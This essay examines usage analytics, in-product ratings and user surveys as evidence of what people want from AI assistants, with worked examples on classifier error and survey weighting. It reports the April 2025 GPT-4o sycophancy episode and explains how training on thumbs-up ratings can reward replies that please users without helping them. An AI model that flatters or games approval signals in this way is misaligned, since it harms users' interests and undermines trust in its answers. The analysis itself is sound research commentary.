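# Usage data and user self-reports as evidence of what people want from AI assistants

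## What the question is and what counts as evidence

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that responds to requests in everyday language. Two of the best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Around a tenth of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, according to an estimate in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by OpenAI's economic research team and the Harvard economist David Deming.

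A company that runs an AI assistant has to decide, for example, how long its answers should be, how readily it should disagree, and whether it should hand over finished work or help the user produce it. Most of these decisions rest partly on a belief about what users want. The company can form that belief by analysing what people do with the assistant, usually with software so that no employee reads the conversations, or by asking them. The two methods can give different results for the same product, and sometimes for the same person. How to weigh those results depends largely on what "want" means and what the company plans to do with the answer.

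### What a provider records and what it has to ask

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) states that the company collects the prompts and files people put into its services, the features they use, the dates and times of their visits, and the feedback they submit on replies. The dates alone show how often people return. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent than about whether people got done what they came for. It also tracks whether they come back daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people return to what is useful. That inference is open to doubt, since people also return out of habit.

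Most of what a provider can draw from these records is either usage analytics or in-product ratings. Usage analytics is the automated analysis of many real conversations, and it outputs only totals and descriptions of groups. An in-product rating is a judgement a user gives inside the assistant, such as a thumbs up or a choice between two replies. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* is a typical example of usage analytics. Software sorted 1.5 million conversations without any researcher reading them, and put 49% of messages under "asking" (for information or advice), 40% under "doing" (drafting, planning, programming) and 11% under "expressing" (mostly reflection and play). Anthropic's counterpart, Anthropic Insights, was called Clio when it first appeared in Anthropic's *Clio* (2024).

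Usage records end with the last message, so a provider cannot see whether the user sent a drafted e-mail, rewrote it or threw it away, or how the user felt about it afterwards. Anthropic (2025) gave this as its reason for building Anthropic Interviewer, a tool that has Claude interview people for ten to fifteen minutes. By June 2026 Anthropic could track use by the hour and see, for example, that recipe requests peaked at six in the evening. But in that month's Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that such data gives little insight into how people feel about AI at work or what they hope for from it, and it used a survey to find out. Answers like these are self-reports, meaning what users say about their use, experience or wishes when asked in a survey or interview.

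Usage records also miss what people want but don't request because they expect the assistant to fail. Anthropic interviewed 125 scientists in its first test of the interviewer. Of these, 91% wanted more help from AI in their research, and many wanted a system that could generate new scientific ideas. In practice they mostly used AI for literature review, code and writing, so a count of their conversations alone would miss their interest in help with new ideas.

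### Three meanings of "what users want"

Suppose a first-year student named Ruth pastes an essay question into an assistant most Sunday evenings and asks for a finished essay. She gives the essays a thumbs up. In a November survey about what she wants from the assistant, she answers that she wants to learn to write. In June, she takes an exam without the assistant, finds she cannot build an argument, and wishes she had spent those Sundays differently.

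Her requests, ratings and weekly return all point to a revealed preference, one inferred from what a person does, for finished essays. Her stated preference, given in the survey, is for teaching. Her considered preference is what she would want after reflection, knowing the consequences. Her regret in June is the nearest thing to evidence of it, but it came too late to help her.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, based on 80,508 interviews with Claude users, includes two respondents in South Korea who could easily look satisfied in a usage record. One described getting excellent grades by memorising what the AI supplied, and feeling self-reproach over it. The other had talked to Claude when a friendship became strained, and lost the friend.

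Self-reports and usage data can differ on how people use AI. In Anthropic's first round of interviews, 65% of participants said AI's main role in their work was collaborating with them on tasks rather than performing the tasks directly. Anthropic had classified 47% of tasks in Claude conversations as collaborative. But the figures come from different people, and the first counts participants while the second counts tasks, so comparing them cannot show that anyone misdescribed their own use.

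Studies that collect both kinds of evidence from the same people are more informative. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting help, with an average rank of 2.06, but its correlation with their actual preferences was about zero. Effort ranked just behind, at 2.18, and had a correlation of 0.597. The two ranks are close, so their order matters less than the lack of any visible link between urgency and what participants preferred. The mismatch was greater in hindsight, with urgency appearing in about 20% of the justifications participants gave on the spot and in 66% of their reflections after the task.

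However, people can describe their own preferences accurately. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people stated how much seven attributes of a reply mattered to them and then rated 29,347 replies from 21 models. People who valued an attribute favoured replies from models that others perceived as strong on it, but not replies that scored higher on text-based measures of it. So a user who asks for clarity may be describing her own taste accurately, but her answer may still be of little use to an engineer who measures clarity by sentence length.

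Part of the trouble is that preferences are hard to put into words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, found that people conveyed their preferences to an AI agent better through choices than through written prompts, and that as few as two choices matched the predictive value of a prompt. Participants also misjudged this, and often picked the less accurate method. This is a good reason to watch behaviour when the aim is to predict what someone will choose. It doesn't help in Ruth's case, because we can already easily predict that she will ask for the essay next Sunday.

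Considered preference is the hardest of the three to measure, because people may not have one until someone prompts them to reflect. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) assumes that people form preferences in new situations by thinking about trade-offs, and it uses dialogues with a language model to help them do so. Something similar happened in Anthropic's large interview study. Many people began by talking about productivity, but other hopes came up when the interviewer asked what that would make possible for them. For example, a wish to automate e-mail became a wish for more time with family.

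But when an interviewer asks what hope lies behind a wish, some people will give a weightier answer just to be agreeable. Researchers also learn of a considered preference only through what someone says on a particular day, in a particular mood. In June, Ruth has just done badly in an exam. In a calmer week, she might add that the essays kept her enrolled through a term of night shifts. Her regret deserves weight, probably more than her thumbs up does, but it can't settle the matter alone.

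### How human judgements train a model

The confusion does more harm because the evidence is used to train assistants as well as to write reports. In the standard method, people see two replies to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use many of these picks to train a second model, called the reward model, which gives each reply a score. Training adjusts the scores until the difference between two of them predicts how likely a person is to prefer one reply to the other. The reward model then scores the assistant's replies in place of people, and further training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely and the low-scoring kinds less so. Companies usually combine several scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply among the things the company tries to reward.

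An alignment signal is any evidence that a company uses to decide how a model should behave or to train it to behave that way, such as a survey finding or a thumbs up. If raters make random errors, these largely cancel out over many comparisons. But if raters share a bias, such as preferring replies that agree with them, the reward model learns to score those replies higher. Training then pushes the assistant toward such replies for every user, including those who never rated anything.

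In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then in use in ChatGPT, that added a reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The updated model showed marked sycophancy, a tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In the company's early assessment, several changes, not only the thumbs data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The small group of users who tried the model before launch had seemed to like it, and OpenAI took their approval, a genuine revealed preference, as a reason to go ahead.

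### How much proof each use needs

A finding can be strong enough for one purpose and much too weak for another. Describing use is the least demanding purpose, and requires only a sample that represents the users in question and categories that the software applies correctly. Chatterji and colleagues could therefore report that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of ChatGPT use, though their study covers only consumer plans. Categorizing conversations correctly is harder than it sounds. Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups study Claude usage and found that a badly worded question can lead the software to sort conversations into misleading categories, an error that is hard to catch when nobody is allowed to read the conversations.

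A description of how people use an assistant doesn't have to show that they are better off, but a claim about what they want needs more evidence than a description of use. OpenAI took the size, growth and high ratings of the "asking" category to show that people value ChatGPT most as an advisor. Perhaps they do, but message counts can't establish this, and ratings of single replies don't show which uses people value most. For example, someone may ask ten idle questions a day but value most the one cover letter that got her a job.

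To set product priorities, the company also needs to know how much a want matters to people and whether the product already meets it, and shares of use are a poor guide to either. Emotional support made up only 6% of the answers about what AI had already done for people in Anthropic's interviews, yet those accounts were among the most affecting the researchers heard, and some came from people living through war. But a mistaken priority typically wastes some months of work and can be reversed, so suggestive evidence from a couple of different sources may be enough. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier. It gave no figure, but it hardly needed one to decide that this use would become a more meaningful part of its safety work.

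Training a model on the evidence requires the most proof, because the change reaches all users at once and few of them will know about it. Training can also make the signal less reliable. A thumbs up may go along with good help fairly reliably among the replies people have seen so far, but prolonged training to earn thumbs up can produce replies that get them without helping. A company that wants to train on a signal therefore needs to know how changes in the assistant's behaviour affect users, both on the day and some weeks later. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was working on measures of long-term usefulness, to go beyond whether someone liked an answer in the moment.

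Ruth's case shows that some conclusions and decisions need more evidence than others. Her Sunday requests, together with those of many similar students, are enough to show that students often ask for finished essays. Her survey answer, if many others agree with it, is a fair reason to build a study mode and see who uses it. Neither is enough to justify training the assistant to write essays more readily or to refuse. The company would first have to know how many users share her regret, and whether an assistant that insisted on teaching would have helped her or sent her to a competitor.

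A team answering such questions does best to start by analysing conversations to find out what people do, then ask users about what the conversations can't show, and then read the ratings with their known biases in mind. Next it compares the results, checking first whether any apparent disagreement is real. If it is, the team has to decide which evidence should count, a problem for which theorists have built formal models of inconsistent preferences. Protecting the people behind the data comes before the final step, changing the model, though choices about privacy and consent will already have limited what the team could collect.

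## How to analyse conversations without reading them

A provider with millions of conversations can have software group similar ones without preset categories, which is called bottom-up sorting, or it can fix a list of categories first and count the conversations in each. Anthropic built Anthropic Insights mainly for bottom-up sorting, while OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* uses fixed categories. Bottom-up sorting can find uses that nobody thought to look for, and fixed categories give counts that a team can repeat next month and compare. A language model reads the conversations in both methods, so how far to trust the results depends on how often the model is wrong, and about what.

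### From conversations to clusters

In Anthropic Insights, the analyst starts with a random sample of conversations and a set of facets, which are questions about each conversation. Code can answer a few of them, such as the number of turns, and Claude answers the rest. If the answer is a number or a choice from a list, the system adds up the results. Open-ended facets take more work. For a facet about the user's task, Claude might summarise one of Ruth's Sunday conversations as "write a first-year essay on the causes of the French Revolution", following an instruction to leave out her name and anything else private.

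The system next converts each of these sentences into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The k-means algorithm then divides the embeddings into a preset number of groups, k. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns each sentence to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its sentences, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It will probably group Ruth's sentence with other student essays, but it could instead group it with questions about French history, because it uses only the distances between embeddings and not how useful a grouping would be to a product team.

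The system drops any cluster below the aggregation threshold, which sets a minimum for both accounts and conversations, so an odd request that only one person makes is left out even if they make it five hundred times. For each remaining cluster, a model reads sample conversations and writes a title and a summary without private details. A model then checks the summaries and removes any cluster whose summary still contains such details. A run can yield thousands of clusters, so the system also arranges them in a hierarchy for browsing, from broad categories such as writing assistance down to specific ones such as help with a dark comedy. Anthropic estimates that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

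To test whether the clusters match what is in the conversations, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics it already knew. They were in several languages, and it created them by starting from broad categories and working down to single transcripts. The system put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is a good result, but the test was fairly easy because a transcript written to fit one category is tidier than a real conversation, in which someone may ask about a tax form and later discuss a divorce.

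Anthropic then ran the system on a million conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans. Web and mobile app development made up more than 10% of them, and writing, research and education each made up between 6% and 10%. The method is most useful for finding smaller clusters that few people would have listed in advance, such as dream interpretation, running tabletop role-playing games, and modelling traffic flow. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more often about elderly care than others were. The method also exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, which no single conversation would have revealed.

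### Fixed categories and what they merge

Chatterji and colleagues randomly sampled messages that people on ChatGPT's consumer plans sent between May 2024 and June 2025. *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT*, a summary from Harvard Business School's AI Institute, puts the sample at about 1.1 million conversations. OpenAI's announcement gives 1.5 million for the study as a whole.

Each classifier in this study is a written instruction to a language model. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which applied the same instructions to a public dataset, reprints some of them. In one, the model must judge whether a user's latest message is likely to be part of some work or employment, and answer only 1 or 0. The instruction includes "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of everything else. With other instructions, the model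 sorts messages into 24 topics, into asking, doing and expressing, and into the work activities listed in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations.

The model's input included up to ten earlier messages for context but nothing about the user's job or education. A request to fix a spreadsheet formula could come from an accountant at work or from someone planning a wedding, so the model's label for it was a guess. The researchers related the labels to users' employment and education only in aggregate, inside a secure data clean room, and found more work use among educated people in well-paid professions.

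Chatterji and colleagues checked the classifiers against human judgement on 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI models. The human annotators often disagreed with one another. Part of the classifiers' error therefore comes from the categories, because a message may have no correct label if two careful readers can't agree whether it is for work.

This amount of error can't overturn the main results, which concern large categories. Practical guidance (28.3%), writing (28.1%) and seeking information (21.3%) together made up nearly 80% of use. Within writing, people more often asked ChatGPT to edit, critique or translate text they already had than to write something new. Writing also accounted for about 40% of work messages. Computer programming made up only 4.2% of all messages, a surprisingly small share next to the coding clusters that Anthropic found. But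 the two companies have different customers, and OpenAI counted messages, which gives long conversations more weight, while Anthropic counted conversations. Neither figure is an estimate of how much people in general want help with code.

More than two-thirds of the growth in non-work messages came from changes among existing users rather than from newcomers with other interests. This suggests that people find personal uses for an assistant as they get used to it, which a company would miss if it surveyed them only at sign-up.

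Fixed categories can also hide differences between users. For a study also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, a total of 202,590 conversations. They sorted the conversations first by OpenAI's topic categories and then with a bottom-up method. With the fixed categories, the results were close to OpenAI's global results, partly because a category like practical guidance puts a question about symptoms together with one about religious practice. With the bottom-up method, ways to earn money online were among the five largest clusters in India and Pakistan, current affairs ranked second in Nigeria, and emotional self-reflection was in the top five only in Brazil. The participants came from a site for paid online micro-work, which probably explains some of the interest in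 online earning.

These participants had consented, so one of the researchers also read 100 conversations per country from those the classifier had labelled as mainly "expressing". Nearly all of them contained a request for information, advice or a task. One Nigerian user, for instance, described paying a large sum to an online seller who had gone silent, and asked what to do. In OpenAI's scheme, "expressing" means neither asking nor doing, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella defined it as sharing emotions, statements or reflections. Their finding that expressing grew to roughly a fifth of conversations therefore can't be compared with OpenAI's 11% of messages, even though the label is the same.

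### OpenAI's recurring figures

OpenAI now repeats the exercise under the name Signals. *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October, covers a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. Anyone can download the data. Users report their own ages, and OpenAI estimates gender from whether first names are typically masculine or feminine.

OpenAI's August commentary on the data, *From asking to doing* (2026), reported that multimedia was the fastest-growing use, making up 7.8% of messages in the second quarter of 2026 and more than one in ten in Brazil and Colombia. In nearly every country, people over 35 were sending a larger share of messages than a year earlier, and their share rose by more than ten percentage points in France and Czechia. OpenAI also reported that people were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work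 as outside it, while "asking" remained the largest category outside work.

OpenAI presented that last result as part of a shift from asking to doing, but it compares work and non-work messages from the same period, so it can't show change over time. In the histories that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected, the share of conversations that delegated a task did not grow over three years. Their sample is small and unusual, and it ends in February 2026, so it doesn't refute OpenAI's claim. It is still a reason to check the monthly data for a trend before repeating that claim.

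Signals leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI acknowledges that the data probably underrepresents business and technical uses. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) makes the same point about education accounts. These omissions can distort trends as well as totals. Technical help fell from nearly 12% of ChatGPT messages to about 5% in the year to July 2025. One likely reason is that programmers moved to specialised coding tools, whose records are kept elsewhere. A product manager who took the fall as a sign of waning interest in coding help would have been wrong, because interest was growing.

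### Correcting for classifier errors

When a classifier looks for something rare, most of what it flags can be wrong even if the classifier is good. Suppose a company wants to know how many conversations involve someone planning to leave a job, and its classifier flags 3% of them. The value of that 3% depends on the classifier's sensitivity, which is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of all other conversations that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged conversations consist of the true cases it caught and the false alarms:

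observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, the true share is 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1%. Of the 3,000 conversations the classifier flags out of 100,000, about 1,020 are true cases and about 1,980 are false alarms. It misses about 110 more true cases. Although the classifier is right about 98% of the time, the company's estimate of 3% would be almost three times the true share.

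Specificity matters far more here than sensitivity. If sensitivity were 0.80 instead of 0.90, the corrected share would rise only to 1.3%. If specificity were 0.99, the corrected share would be 2.2%, and at 0.97 it would be zero, because false alarms would account for everything the classifier flagged. So the team has to know the specificity very precisely, and a small validation set can't provide that precision. Suppose the team checks the classifier against 149 conversations, as many as Chatterji and colleagues used, and finds that it wrongly flags three of the 145 that have nothing to do with leaving a job. The estimated specificity is then about 0.98, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.94 to 0.996, so the true share could be anything from zero to about 2.9%.

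Classification errors usually distort the shares of larger categories less. If a classifier correctly labels 90% of the conversations that belong to a category and 90% of those that don't, an observed share of 49% corrects to 48.75%, because the errors nearly cancel. Trends are also fairly reliable. When error rates stay constant, the observed change equals the true change multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so errors make a change look smaller but don't create one. If OpenAI's work classifier had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, an observed rise in non-work messages from 53% to 70% would reflect a true rise of about 21 points, not 17. This relationship may not hold if the classifier's prompt or model changes partway through the series, or if the conversations become harder to classify.

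Rare uses are often the ones that matter most for safety. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that an exchange could distort a user's view of reality, lead them to value judgements that are not their own, or prompt them to act against their values. The severe forms are very rare. If such a pattern occurred in one conversation in a thousand, the classifier from the example above would flag about 2.1% of conversations, and about 96% of those flags would be false. Even with a specificity of 0.999, false alarms would slightly outnumber true cases. These error rates are illustrative and are not those of Sharma and colleagues, but anyone who reports a share that small needs to publish error rates measured on a large number of ordinary conversations.

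### Where the clusters mislead

In August 2026 Anthropic published its guidance for outside researchers who work with Anthropic Insights, the *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"*. In it, Anthropic is unusually frank about the tool's faults, several of which would be hard to spot from the results.

If a facet requires a judgement about every conversation, Claude will produce one even when the conversation gives no grounds for it. Anthropic's example is a facet for the user's attitude to running. Given a request for book recommendations, Claude might answer that the user dislikes running and prefers to sit still. This does the most damage when the facet is for what went wrong in a conversation. Claude then reports a problem in every conversation, including the ones that went well, so specificity is zero and the correction formula doesn't work. Anthropic advises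 researchers to include an answer such as "nothing notable", or to use a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations before clustering.

Cluster descriptions also tend to make conversations sound worse than they were. The prompt that produces them slightly favours clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which helps a safety team that would rather check a false alarm than miss a real case. Claude's tendency to find fault adds to this bias. Legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice", and agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". The second label could do harm in a study of what users want, because a team might train an assistant to agree less based on conversations in which the user was right.

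The published accuracy figures do not settle these doubts, because they come from facets about topics. Anthropic found that roughly 3% of conversations did not clearly match the description of their cluster, and it warns against citing that figure, or the others in the original paper, for facets that judge Claude's behaviour or a user's emotional state. It is much easier to tell that a conversation is about tax than that the user was frustrated.

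Judgements of that kind also need checking. In another study Anthropic compared Claude's answers with those of human raters on questions such as whether Claude had pushed back against the user. The raters could read these conversations because the users had opted in to sharing them, for example by submitting feedback or reporting a bug. This is the right sort of test, but conversations that led to a bug report probably went worse than most.

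Cluster sizes are unreliable too. Claude may describe the same activity differently in two conversations, which can split one topic across several clusters. Small topics can be grouped together, and the system merges some clusters that would be too small to report alone. Two runs on the same conversations will produce different clusters. So if help with cover letters fell from 2% to 1.5% between two reports, the algorithm may only have grouped the conversations differently.

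Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, but Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. If someone asks for help with a CV and then admits to being terrified of unemployment, the conversation may be counted only as a job application. Topics that people tend to raise after starting with something else will therefore be undercounted.

Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is and open-ended clusters to learn what each category contains. This is sound advice for any provider. For example, a team could use clusters to discover that students ask for finished essays, write a yes-or-no question to identify those requests, and measure the question's error rates before publishing a percentage.

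### Three outside studies of Claude

Anthropic wrote the guidance for a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude use. The groups came from Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The partnerships began in February 2026. Each group wrote its own facets, tried them out on WildChat, and had a last chance to revise them. Anthropic then ran each set on about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, while METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, using conversations from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

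The groups never saw a Claude conversation, so they couldn't check whether a cluster's label was right. Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before passing it on. For each study, they removed or edited clusters that covered between 3% and 4.3% of conversations, mostly to avoid publicising ways around Claude's safeguards. Outside privacy specialists tried to identify users from the results and failed. Anthropic chose groups it already knew and paid for the runs, but the groups were free to ask questions that might reflect badly on Anthropic and to publish the answers. Anthropic could review their write-ups for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but had no say over their conclusions.

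Testing on WildChat was supposed to make up for this, since anyone can read WildChat and compare the labels with the text. But Anthropic found that some questions that had worked well on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. A facet on whether the user is angry may do well on short stories and badly on a long debugging session full of the word "kill". A classifier's sensitivity and specificity depend on the conversations it is tested on, so a good score on one set doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Anthropic's own teams deal with this by rewording a question many times over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't, because every new round of results would have needed another privacy review. Anthropic withheld one of Oxford's facets because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading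 descriptions. A test set of Claude conversations that users had agreed to let researchers read would probably catch more of these errors than WildChat does.

In Oxford's early results, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. But the same model judged both sides of each conversation from the same text, so some of the correlation may come from the judge. A model that reads a chat as friendly may well score both parties as warm. Even if the correlation is real, cheerful users may be making Claude warmer.

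METR asked Claude to estimate how long coding tasks would have taken without AI, and measured the speed-up as the ratio of that estimate to the time the work actually took. Its preliminary finding is that newer models save more time. METR also checked Claude's estimates against known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two correlated. They could still correlate if every estimate were double the true time, which would double the apparent speed-up. The comparison between older and newer models is safer because such an error would affect both.

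### How far to trust Stanford's finding

The Stanford group reported that in over half of Claude conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people give AI their low-stakes work and keep the rest for themselves. If the Stanford group is right, users want help with things that matter to them, and a company that tests its assistant mainly on trivial requests is testing it on the wrong tasks.

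Users mostly kept control of the work they delegated. The group's paper, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), classed 72% of conversations as led by the human, and users more often adapted Claude's output than used it verbatim. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, a detailed summary of the pilot, reports that consequential or high-stakes work made up 56% of the conversations that contained an actionable task. The share of all conversations would be lower. For example, if one conversation in five had no actionable task, it would be about 45%.

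Some of the tool's known faults barely affect this result. The levels of consequence appear to be fixed answers that the system tallies, so unstable clusters and lurid cluster descriptions don't matter. Excluding conversations without an actionable task also means Claude doesn't have to rate the stakes of idle chat.

Classification errors matter more for judgements about stakes, which Anthropic's published accuracy figures don't cover. The wording is also broad, since almost any e-mail to a colleague affects somebody else. Claude's tendency to point out problems suggests that any errors it makes will overstate the stakes. If it recognised 95% of consequential tasks but also labelled a quarter of the minor ones consequential, a true share of 44% would be measured as 56%. Such errors could distort the study's figure for high-stakes work alone, 12%, even more. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and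 a specificity of 0.95, the corrected figure would be about 8%. If the specificity were 0.90 instead, it would be 2.5%.

One result suggests that the labels reflect real differences between conversations. Conversations labelled high-stakes averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for tasks with small and easily reversed effects, and software can count turns without relying on Claude's judgement. But this is only moderate support, because a longer conversation also gives Claude more material in which to find something serious.

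It seems safe to conclude that people often bring consequential work to Claude, especially when they want legal or financial guidance, where the group found the highest stakes. This justifies testing the assistant thoroughly on such requests, but it doesn't establish that consequential work makes up most use, and a company should not quote "over half" as a count. The study also doesn't show whether anyone acted on the answers.

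The group also found friction, such as a misunderstanding or a refusal, in 49.7% of conversations. Claude finds fault too often, so this figure may well be too high, although the facet evidently allowed Claude to report no friction. In 78.7% of the conversations with friction, users tried to recover, for example by clarifying the request or correcting a mistake. We know less about the remaining fifth, where some users may have given up in annoyance and others may have decided that the flawed answer would do.

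### What conversation records leave out

Conversation records end with the last message, so they leave out much of what determines whether an answer was useful. Analysts sometimes infer satisfaction from a user's next message, but there may not be one. Anthropic has studied how skilfully people use AI with a framework of 24 behaviours, only 11 of which are directly visible in conversations, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The other 13, such as being open with others about having used AI, happen elsewhere. Similarly, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella could see people in India and Brazil asking ChatGPT about symptoms, but not whether the answers were accurate or whether those people would have been better off seeing a doctor.

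A provider also sees only the conversations people have with its own product. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's participants may also have used Gemini or the assistant built into WhatsApp, and any such conversations would be missing from their ChatGPT histories. It is therefore risky to treat a small category as evidence of little demand. Someone who writes code with one assistant and asks another about recipes will look like a programmer to the first company and a cook to the second, and both might build the wrong product for her.

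People often don't ask for things they expect the assistant to do badly, so some wishes can show up in usage data only after the product improves. For example, OpenAI's multimedia share rose to 7.8% after the company released a new image model in April 2026. Many of these users probably wanted pictures earlier, but the records contained little trace of this until the product could provide them. Refusals can have the opposite effect. If an assistant turns down medical questions for a few months, users learn to stop asking, and the fall in requests looks like a fall in interest.

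People who don't use an assistant leave no conversations to analyse. By August 2026 OpenAI counted more than a billion users, but that still left out most of the world's population, and there is no reason to assume that the rest want the same things. Some can't afford a suitable device, and some live in countries where OpenAI doesn't operate. Others tried the assistant and left. OpenAI still has their earlier conversations but can't tell from them who switched to a competitor and who gave up on AI assistants altogether.

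## How to ask users through surveys and interviews

To learn what people did with an answer, or why they stopped using an assistant, a company has to ask them. It must decide whom to ask, how to recruit them, whether to offer fixed answers, what period to cover and how to turn the replies into figures. Each choice can introduce error, and surveying 80,000 people instead of 800 doesn't reduce most of these errors.

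### Whom to ask

Coverage error arises when some of the people a claim is about had no chance to answer. A survey of a company's own users can support claims about those users, but people often cite such surveys as evidence of what everyone wants. In February 2026, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults, and about half said they used chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Pew's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) found that 44% of US adults used ChatGPT and 6% used Claude. A survey of Claude users therefore covers about one in eight American chatbot users.

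People who don't use chatbots can be worth asking too. Six in ten non-users told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason they don't use them, while fewer than a third said the same of not knowing how. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year. A company that asked only its users would miss this and might spend a lot on tutorials that few non-users would open.

Even a survey of a company's own users can miss some of them. When Anthropic invited Claude users to be interviewed in December 2025, it limited the invitation to personal accounts at least two weeks old, which left out newcomers and business customers. A pop-up in the app also can't reach people who have stopped using it, and they probably know most about what was wrong with the product. A team can't detect these omissions, called coverage error, from the answers alone. It has to compare its sample with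 an outside source or notice that nobody in the sample has given up on the product.

### How to recruit them

Non-response error arises when the people who answer differ from those who could have answered but didn't. Pop-ups are prone to it because frequent users are more likely to see them, and those who accept tend to have free time and opinions to share. For example, one participant in the December interviews, who published the full transcript as *anthropic research subject #80,508*, had read about the tool a few days earlier and was curious about it as someone who builds technology.

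Researchers exclude some respondents when they clean the data. Anthropic's study began with 112,846 interviews, according to an appendix that the blogger benn quotes in *Compacting*. Anthropic discarded about 32,000 of them as "spammy, unserious, or extremely minimal". Removing spam makes sense, but a very short interview may come from someone who doesn't want much from AI. Such people were already less likely to accept the invitation, so discarding their interviews could make them even more underrepresented.

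Research firms offer two other ways to recruit. For the Anthropic Public Record, a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, Anthropic (2026) hired YouGov, a polling firm whose panel members sign up to take surveys online. YouGov filled quotas for age, gender, education and ethnicity in each state. Pew instead recruits its panel from randomly chosen home addresses, so only people it invites can join. Random recruitment is slower and more expensive, but it gives a better basis for claims about a whole country.

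Non-response often leaves a sample that doesn't match the population. A provider can check for this in its usage records by comparing how often respondents open the assistant with how often everyone it invited does.

### Weighting the sample

Suppose a company asks its users whether they want a new feature. Heavy users make up 20% of all users but 60% of respondents, and they like the idea much more than other users do.

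| Group | Share of users | Share of respondents | Want the feature | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 20% | 60% | 70% | 1/3 |
| Others | 80% | 40% | 30% | 2 |

The raw result gives each group its share of the respondents:

0.60 × 70% + 0.40 × 30% = 54%

Weighting gives each group its share of the users instead:

0.20 × 70% + 0.80 × 30% = 38%

The company gets the same result if it weights each respondent by their group's share of users divided by that group's share of respondents. The survey showed a majority for the feature only because of who answered it.

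Weighting makes the result less precise, because the company relies heavily on the few light users who replied. With 1,000 respondents, the weighted result is about as precise as one from 600 respondents who needed no weighting. Weighting also reduces precision in the Public Record, a larger survey. It aimed for about 1,000 people in most states, whatever their population, so its national figures need very uneven weights. Anthropic gives a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, compared with about 0.4 for a simple random sample of the same size.

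Weighting also assumes that the light users who answered resemble those who didn't. If light users who want the feature were twice as likely to reply as those who don't, the true share among light users would be about 18%, not the 30% in the table, and the overall figure would be 28%, not 38%. Researchers couldn't detect this from the survey data alone. The same problem could affect the Public Record, which Anthropic weighted by state, age, gender, education and ethnicity. People who join an online panel may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, and these weights would not correct for that.

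Weighting survey responses cannot make up for a group with no respondents, such as people who have deleted the app. It also doesn't help if people misunderstood the question, forgot what they did or were too embarrassed to say.

### What to ask, and about what period

Choosing between closed questions, which come with a list of answers, and open questions involves much the same trade-off as choosing between fixed categories and clusters. But people answering an open question mention only what comes to mind, so the share who mention something is usually well below the share who would agree with it if asked. A few dozen open interviews can supply the list of answers for a closed survey.

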